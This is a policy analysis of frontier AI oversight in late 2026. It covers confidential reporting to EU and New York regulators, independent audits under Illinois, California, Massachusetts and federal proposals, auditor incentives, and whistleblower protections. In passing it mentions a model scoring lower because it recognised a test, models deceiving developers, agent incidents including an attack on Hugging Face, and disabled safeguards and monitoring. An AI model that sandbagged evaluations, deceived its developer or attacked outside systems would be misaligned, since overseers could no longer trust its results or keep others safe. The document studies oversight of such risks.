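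Gauci's best evidence about European law weakens the company's position. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring firm cited trade secrecy when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned. The EU's Court of Justice held that secrecy does not automatically justify refusal, and that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests. Margoni and King name this approach in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026). The case concerned a person's right to an explanation under data protection law, but it would be odd if a company could use secrecy more freely against a regulator, which can keep the information confidential, than against a member of the public, who need not do so.

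### New York's DIGIT office

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) depends more on what companies send it. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. Large frontier developers must each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs.

The New York Legislature requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to keep reports on internal use from everyone except authorised staff. It also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, which lets journalists and others ask to see government documents.

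The exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, which deals with published documents, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist who asked for a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply. A court might well correct the mistake. The general public records law also exempts trade secrets, but a summary can contain embarrassing facts that are not trade secrets. The Legislature could fix the error by changing one section number.

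The final act, unlike the original version, gives DIGIT no express power to demand passages that a company has redacted from its framework. DIGIT could try to obtain them through a rule requiring companies to submit their frameworks, but a company might argue that "framework" in the act refers to the published version.

Even if DIGIT won that argument, it would have trouble promising secrecy. The act's own exemption from public records law does not mention frameworks, so DIGIT would have to rely on the general exemptions for each redacted passage. The Legislature should therefore give DIGIT the power to demand the full text and exempt that text from public records law. A bill in the New York Legislature would instead have an outside verifier check each year whether a company's redactions were lawful.

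When DIGIT shares confidential reports with other public bodies, it may consider the risk to trade secrets but does not have to. The act does not require it to warn the company. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, so a summary written for safety officials could become evidence in a lawsuit by the Attorney General's new enforcement unit.

If the reports can be used in court, companies may have lawyers write the summaries and leave out doubts that engineers would have mentioned. But a ban on using them in court would let a company protect itself by confessing. A better compromise would let the Attorney General use the reports but reduce the penalty for a company that disclosed a problem promptly and fully.

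### Penalties for leaks

The RAISE Act contains no penalty for an official who leaks a report. New York's general ethics law forbids state officials to disclose confidential information that they learn at work, but companies could reasonably ask for a specific offence of leaking these reports.

The federal Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. It does not apply to DIGIT's staff, who are New York officials. If DIGIT sent a summary to a federal agency, a federal official who leaked it could be prosecuted under the Act, but a DIGIT official who leaked the same summary could not.

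Baker Botts point out that the Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", so a later statute or regulation that authorises an agency to publish AI companies' information could remove the Act's protection. Federal agencies already differ widely in what they may publish. The National Transportation Safety Board may publish accident data that contains trade secrets, while the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how a company makes its drugs.

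Federal public records law protects companies' confidential information more than it used to. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Companies no longer have to prove that publication would cause them substantial competitive harm. In 2023 a federal appeals court added that an agency's general promises of transparency do not cancel such an assurance. A federal agency should therefore give its own assurance of privacy before it receives any reports from New York.

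### Sharing reports between states

A company may send its summary of internal-use risk to New York while its most capable model runs in a data centre elsewhere. Narayan points out that companies sometimes run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. For the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

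Narayan proposes that states share reports over an existing financial-regulatory platform. This would need no new legislation, because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services and the RAISE Act already allows it to transfer reports. States would not each have to build their own secure system, and officials could more easily notice if a company had told two states different things.

New York's exemption protects transferred reports from requests under New York's public records law, but not from requests under the law of another state that receives a copy. If that state had no suitable exemption, a competitor could request the report there. DIGIT should therefore share a report only with states that can lawfully keep it secret, or let officials elsewhere read it on the platform without downloading it. Read-only access may not be enough if the other state's law treats a document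 that officials can consult as a public record.

The EU has a stricter rule for foreign regulators. Under Article 78, the Commission may exchange confidential information only with those that have agreed to guarantee adequate confidentiality.

### The comparison with bank supervision

Banking supervisors have long combined wide access with secrecy. Examiners review a bank's loans, internal reports and controls, and some work on site full time at the largest banks. Their access does not depend on the bank deciding that something counts as an incident. They share their conclusions with the bank, which generally may not publish its rating or their report.

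State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September their umbrella group published a list of questions examiners may ask about a bank's use of AI and documents they may request, along with a way to sort uses by risk. A similar manual would help states examine frontier AI developers consistently and let companies know in advance which records to keep.

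New York may move in this direction. At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would require state-licensed "frontier examiners" to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. An examiner who already knew the company's systems could have started sooner and asked better questions.

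Bank examiners have two advantages that AI examiners would lack. First, they can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum and a borrower's repayments with the contract, whereas there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Second, a bank needs a charter, which the authorities can revoke. A frontier developer in New York has to register, but it can operate without DIGIT approving its safety practices.

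The reasons for secrecy also differ between banking and AI. If a supervisor announced that a bank was weak, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Deposit insurance partly makes up for this secrecy, since most customers would get their money back. A frontier developer has no depositors, and no insurance scheme protects people from a dangerous model. AI regulators therefore have less reason to hide their overall verdict on a company's safety, though they still have good reason to keep its methods and security weaknesses secret.

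Regulators with confidential access to a company may still fail to act on what they learn. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found.

### Objections to confidential oversight

Critics can object that confidential disclosure still leaves the public uninformed. If a regulator reads an alarming test result and does nothing, the public is no safer and cannot hold anyone responsible. New York's annual report will help only a little. DIGIT must publish anonymised information about incidents from January 2028, but there are so few large frontier developers that the report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. With five companies on the register, a reader could probably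 link an accident to the company that delayed a release that month.

DIGIT could publish much more about its own work without revealing trade secrets, including how many documents it had demanded, how often companies answered late, how many reports it had passed to the Attorney General and how long it took to respond to incidents. A legislative committee or inspector general could also read a sample of the confidential files and report publicly on whether officials had acted reasonably.

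A regulator may also come to see things as the industry does. It needs staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to. Secrecy makes this bias harder to notice. The companies also pay for DIGIT, although the department sets the charges and a company cannot withhold payment to punish a critical report. In Europe, the Commission must consider an outside expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff and resources. The expert must also declare any interests. The same checks would be useful for a regulator's permanent staff, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had supervised.

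Regulators that hold companies' confidential information can be hacked. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had accessed officials' emails containing sensitive information about those banks' finances. Someone who hacked an AI regulator might find unfixed security weaknesses at several companies at once.

Regulators can best protect confidential material by holding fewer copies of it. Evaluators can test a model on the company's own machines, so that its weights stay there, and an official can read a security plan on site and take away only a conclusion. The company could later change the plan without the regulator noticing, unless the regulator kept a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. If the Commission makes a company switch off its logs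 during a remote evaluation, the company may not notice an intruder using the evaluators' account.

The hardest objection to confidential access to answer is that the public cannot judge either the company or the regulator. If DIGIT announced that it had examined a model and found the company's safeguards adequate, an outsider could not tell whether it had run a hundred tests or read a two-page summary. DIGIT could publish the standard it applied, the kind of evidence it saw and the doubts that remained, while keeping the test methods secret. People would still have to trust DIGIT about the rest, so they would need assurance from someone who had also seen the evidence and worked for neither the company nor the state.

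## Independent audits of AI companies

In an independent audit, an outside body compares what a company does with a stated requirement, such as a law or the company's own frontier AI framework, and reports whether the two match. The auditor can read material the company would never publish and give the public a verdict on it. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

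### What an audit is

A company might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. This test is a model evaluation, which measures what a model can do. In a red-team exercise, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous instructions out of the model despite its safeguards. An auditor checks whether the company ran the evaluation before release, whether the managers who approved the release saw the score, and whether the company added the safeguards it had promised. The auditor might do this without using the model at all. A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Certifiers often rely on audits, but an audit can also end with a list of failures and no certificate.

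The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* loosely describes the new requirement as a safety audit of frontier models, but the statute does not require the auditor to test a model. A company could pass or fail the audit regardless of how dangerous its model is, because the auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 50 of 100 attempts at a weapons-related task. The model succeeds in 45, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor checking only compliance would find nothing wrong, but one checking adequacy would ask why the threshold was 50 and whether the model might have scored lower because it recognised the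 test.

A compliance audit can settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found out whether the company had assigned risk tiers to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been harder to settle, because OpenAI called the relevant wording ambiguous and the auditor would have had to choose an interpretation. Compliance audits also give companies another reason to make vague promises.

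To judge adequacy, an auditor needs a standard the company did not write. According to the California Assembly, an early version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. The final law contains neither the commission nor the two sets.

### The Illinois audit

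Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The state's requirement that developers have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have little conduct under the Illinois rules to examine. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

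The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence or the state's approval.

These independence rules leave gaps. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the company would surely count, but a lucrative consulting contract might not. The act also lets a company keep the same auditor indefinitely, and does not stop the lead auditor from taking a job with the company the day after signing the report.

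The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. An auditor must therefore check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but does not have to check whether it reported every critical safety incident to the state, because that duty is in another section.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets and security, it may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or use the company's models.

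The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw.

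The company receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the company may still give them the redacted version. The usual limits on redaction apply, but the company initially decides which of the auditor's criticisms officials can read.

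The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records law, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain the full text sometimes, perhaps by subpoena. Because of this exemption, Illinois could require the auditor to send the full text directly to the state without exposing it to competitors.

A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, skipping the first one would be cheaper, unless the Attorney General added penalties for related violations or the bad publicity cost the company more. Morrison Foerster explains that a company in Illinois may follow an equivalent federal regime instead of the state's only if that regime also requires independent audits. California and New York set no such condition.

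### Other designs

Lawmakers elsewhere have given outside bodies different questions to answer.

| Design | Question for the outside body | Frequency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Did the company comply with its framework and the related legal duties? | Yearly | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Did the company follow its own framework? | Yearly | Federal bill |
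| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? | At least every six months | Federal bill |
| Massachusetts proposal | Could the company's models cause a catastrophe? | Every four months | Passed by the state Senate only |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the audit; neither law makes companies hire an auditor | None set | Law; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 |

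The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require both kinds of audit. Its yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois and would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

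To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The assessment would cover models in internal use as well as released ones. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first.

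Under the bill's standard of adequacy, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the probability of the disaster is below 2 per cent. A verifier who estimates it at 1 per cent would approve the safeguards, and one who estimates it at 3 per cent would not. Nobody can yet measure such a probability reliably enough to say who is right. The Commerce Department could narrow the disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

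California has tried to create a supply of trustworthy auditors before requiring AI companies to use them. Lawmakers planned to require audits from 2030 in SB 53 but dropped this to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills about auditors, AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) and SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

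The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider the auditors' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. Companies do not have to hire these organisations, which may charge market rates but not fees that depend on the result.

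A company might still want an audit because it could use the results in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for an audit, but it also gives companies a reason to pay a lenient auditor for approval.

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but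 legislators removed that ban.

### The dispute over Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version contains no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the bill in early December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill will die if they do not agree by 5 January 2027, when the session ends.

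The evaluators would assess each large developer's models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that companies would have to publish the results, but the state could not use them to halt development. A related text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, combines a yearly compliance audit with a risk report that the company would update at least every 180 days. Each update would compare the level of each risk with that in the previous report.

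Anthropic and AI safety groups support the evaluations, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. CFi.CN reports that Anthropic believes the industry should not grade its own safety. OpenAI argues that such frequent reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. It would prefer that other states copy Illinois's yearly audit. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also concerned about confusion.

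OpenAI's point about delay is strongest if a company must wait for the evaluators before releasing a model. If the reviews follow a fixed calendar, a company could release a defensive model between them, although its staff would still have to spend time helping the evaluators. OpenAI's case for uniform rules is sound as far as paperwork goes, but a yearly compliance audit would not answer Massachusetts's question. It would also often come too late. For example, a yearly auditor might have examined GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only after months of public use.

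### When the company pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five more years, so that the relationship is worth $10 million. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, honesty would cost the auditor $5 million on average. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will expose a lenient report, an auditor who cares only about money will be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $100 million:

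5% × $100 million = 50% × $10 million

Illinois forbids a company to make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Because there are very few large frontier developers, a specialised auditor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its business.

Credit rating agencies provide unusually clear evidence that it matters who pays. They once charged investors for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In a 2012 study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees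 or had lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from giving higher ratings.

The problem gets worse when auditors sell other services to the same client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to those companies. Lawmakers could impose a similar ban on AI auditors, who might otherwise help design a company's tests and then judge whether it had carried them out properly.

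The most direct remedy is for the state to assign the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

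The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a company's compliance with a vague framework. Still, Illinois could adopt much of the design. From January 2027 its emergency management agency will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the act. If lawmakers let it collect audit fees in the same way, the agency could choose the auditors, pay them and have a second team repeat part of their work.

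Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can lose by being critical. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. If the AI auditor in the example could keep a client for only one more year, the relationship would be worth $2 million instead of $10 million, and exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $20 million to keep it honest. But a new auditor must learn how the company works, and frequent rotation is impractical if only three or four firms can do the job.

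Auditors risk more by writing a lenient report if they can be held liable for it. Investors can sue an accounting firm that approved false accounts in a company's share offering. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and no penalty for a careless AI auditor. The FRONTIER Act would instead take away a verifier's licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored.

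The threat of losing a licence could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to find the serious ones. Very heavy penalties could leave few auditors in business. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal reduced the number of dominant accounting firms from five to four, and AI auditing has no comparable group of established firms.

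### Qualified people and sufficient access

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. The Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to uneven audits and distrust. TechCA and other industry associations also opposed the bill in 2025, according to the California Senate. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on.

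The Chamber was right that a registration number does not show whether an auditor is any good. The comparison with accounting supports its point, because accountants check companies' books against detailed rules, and AI safety does not yet have such rules. But the final laws partly address the objection. The state must publish its criteria under SB 813 a year before registration becomes compulsory under AB 1405. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have started the registry in 2027. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from weak criteria.

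Illinois will need auditors before California's registry has to open. The work may not require many people. If ten companies each needed eight people for three months a year, compliance audits would occupy 20 full-time staff. Evaluating the companies' models would take about 28 more if each company needed eight people for six weeks, three times a year. But these people must understand frontier models, know how to examine an organisation and have no stake in the client, and AI companies are trying to hire the same experts.

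Under the Illinois act, an accounting firm could bring in outside specialists to fill gaps in its knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract parts of an assessment but would hold it responsible for the whole. It also allows for the shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one until a year after the first licensed verifier can take on a client. This avoids an impossible requirement, but the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

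Auditors also need access as well as skill. Dated records may be enough to check whether a company tested a model before release, but to check whether its monitoring works, auditors need to see it in operation and talk to the people who run it. When outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, they found gaps that would have been hard to detect from documents alone. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as records, which is clearer than the Illinois wording. Its licensed verifiers would also have to describe in their reports any material limits on their access.

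Even an auditor with these rights has to know what to ask for. If a company left a test that went badly off the list it gave the auditor, the auditor might never find it in millions of files, though the engineer who ran the test could point to it in a minute.

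## Employees as a source of information for regulators

Employees can point officials to missing records. For example, an engineer who worked on a company's summary of the risks from using its models internally can say which assessments the summary leaves out. Employees can also report things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager dismissing a worrying result in a meeting, or a team turning off monitoring when it slows an experiment.

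Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers write in a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one incident involving its agents, until outside investigators found it. Any employee who knew about the incident could have told the authorities during those weeks. But employees cannot report an incident that no one at the company noticed, which OpenAI says was the case with the attack on Hugging Face.

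### California's protections

SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Courts may have to decide who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

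A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee does not have to be right. Covered employees may warn of a catastrophic danger before anything happens, because the definition of a critical safety incident only determines which employees are covered. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's late amendments, misreads the law in suggesting that it mostly protects reports made after someone has been hurt.

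Covered employees may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. That law now covers more than it used to, because SB 53 made it illegal for a large frontier developer to violate its own framework or mislead the public about it.

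California law also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee who made a report on its investigation. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that the chief executive had kept them uninformed, and a channel like this would have given them a second source of information.

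Anonymous reporting may not prevent a company from identifying the employee who made a report. If only six people saw a test result, a report about it narrows the possible authors to those six, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company to look for the author. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under SB 53.

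According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. The employee must show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. When considering a temporary injunction, a judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction.

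These rules on proof are valuable because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes.

### Other American laws and the EU's reporting tool

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* copies most of California's rules, and the Illinois versions take effect on 1 January 2027. Employees in Illinois can also report to the state's emergency management agency, which receives the company's incident reports. But the act's penalty clause does not mention retaliation, and the act creates no private right to sue. An employee who faced retaliation would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lawmakers amended to cover good-faith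 reports of violations of the AI law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees; all employees who report a violation | Catastrophic risks, if a covered employee reports them | Attorney General and federal authorities; any government agency for violations |
| Illinois | Covered employees; all employees under the general law | Catastrophic risks; the general law also covers other substantial and specific dangers | Same, plus the emergency management agency |
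| New York (general labour law) | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill) | Employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies |
| European Union | People with a professional connection to the company | Only if they may breach the AI Act | AI Office |

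Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Both versions would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration.

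The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from 2026, could weaken whistleblower protection for some employees. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a court applied this suspension to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, covered employees in California would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law would probably remain in force, because the draft exempts generally applicable laws.

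At the end of November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of companies that provide general-purpose models (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can send documents anonymously in any EU language, and officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning their identity. These questions are useful because anonymous tips are often too vague to act on.

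At first, people who used the EU tool had no legal protection if their employer punished them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. A researcher in San Francisco would still take a risk by using it, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities that staff may report to.

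### Agreements that keep staff silent

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing a company's information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. Companies use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, but a broadly worded one can also make staff afraid to show a regulator evidence of wrongdoing.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by not signing. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate hearing that those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement. Outsiders could not know whether former staff were quiet because they had no concerns or because they wanted to keep their shares.

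After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

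SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. For example, OpenAI could not legally make a safety researcher agree to get its permission before reporting a breach to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not ban non-disparagement agreements that restrict only public criticism, so it would not have given Kokotajlo the right to warn the public. It also does not mention former employees, who may still have shares to lose.

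### Giving a trade secret to the government

Even without a confidentiality agreement, a company could threaten to sue an employee for stealing trade secrets. Congress added an immunity to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 so that employers could not "bully whistleblowers" in this way, as Troutman Pepper, a law firm, recounts. Under U.S. Code's *Title 18*, a person who discloses a trade secret is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they:

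- disclose it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer; and
- do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal. Suppose an engineer believes that the company with the secret puzzle test has published a false result. Since SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the engineer can send the test's method to the Attorney General in confidence. If the engineer instead thinks the result is accurate but the test is poor, there may be no suspected violation, so the immunity may not apply. SB 53 might still bar retaliation if the poor test concealed a catastrophic danger, but as a state law it cannot block a federal trade secret claim. The engineer could avoid this problem by reporting the danger without describing the method, though the report would be harder to check.

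The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. It also does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18*, an annotated version of the statute. A company can sue first and leave the employee to prove that the conditions for immunity were met. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes the first case in which a court granted the immunity, in which a dismissed manager had given company secrets to her lawyer.

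### A contractor

An early version of SB 53 would have protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. This is a large gap because contractors do much of the industry's safety testing. Suppose a freelance tester finds that a company released a model without a safeguard its framework required. The tester would have immunity for giving the state trade secrets in confidence, since that immunity covers any individual, but the company could end the contract in response.

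The tester could argue that they are an employee. California's labour code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. That would be hard for an AI developer to show about testing AI models. But the code has many exceptions, and the tester would only find out whether they count as an employee by suing. The staff of an outside evaluation company would have an even weaker case, because they already have another employer. New York's law would be a safer basis for the tester's claim, if it applied to the job.

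### A risk that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer fears that a model in internal use could attack outside computers, and the company has followed its framework and told the public nothing false. SB 53 protects the engineer's report to the Attorney General only if the engineer is a covered employee and reasonably believes the attack could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the law's threshold for catastrophe. An engineer who expects 40 deaths has no clear protection, nor does one who works on computing infrastructure and has no responsibility for safety.

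Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. To be sure of SB 53's protection, that employee would have had to predict a far larger disaster than the one that happened. The federal proposals would require only a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that courts have applied to government employees for decades without demanding a catastrophe. Engineers could also judge this standard more easily, since hardly anyone can estimate in advance whether a cyberattack will cost $900 million or $1.1 billion.

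### An employee who goes to the press

If the engineer gives the same information to a newspaper, neither SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity protects them, even if the danger is imminent. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent.

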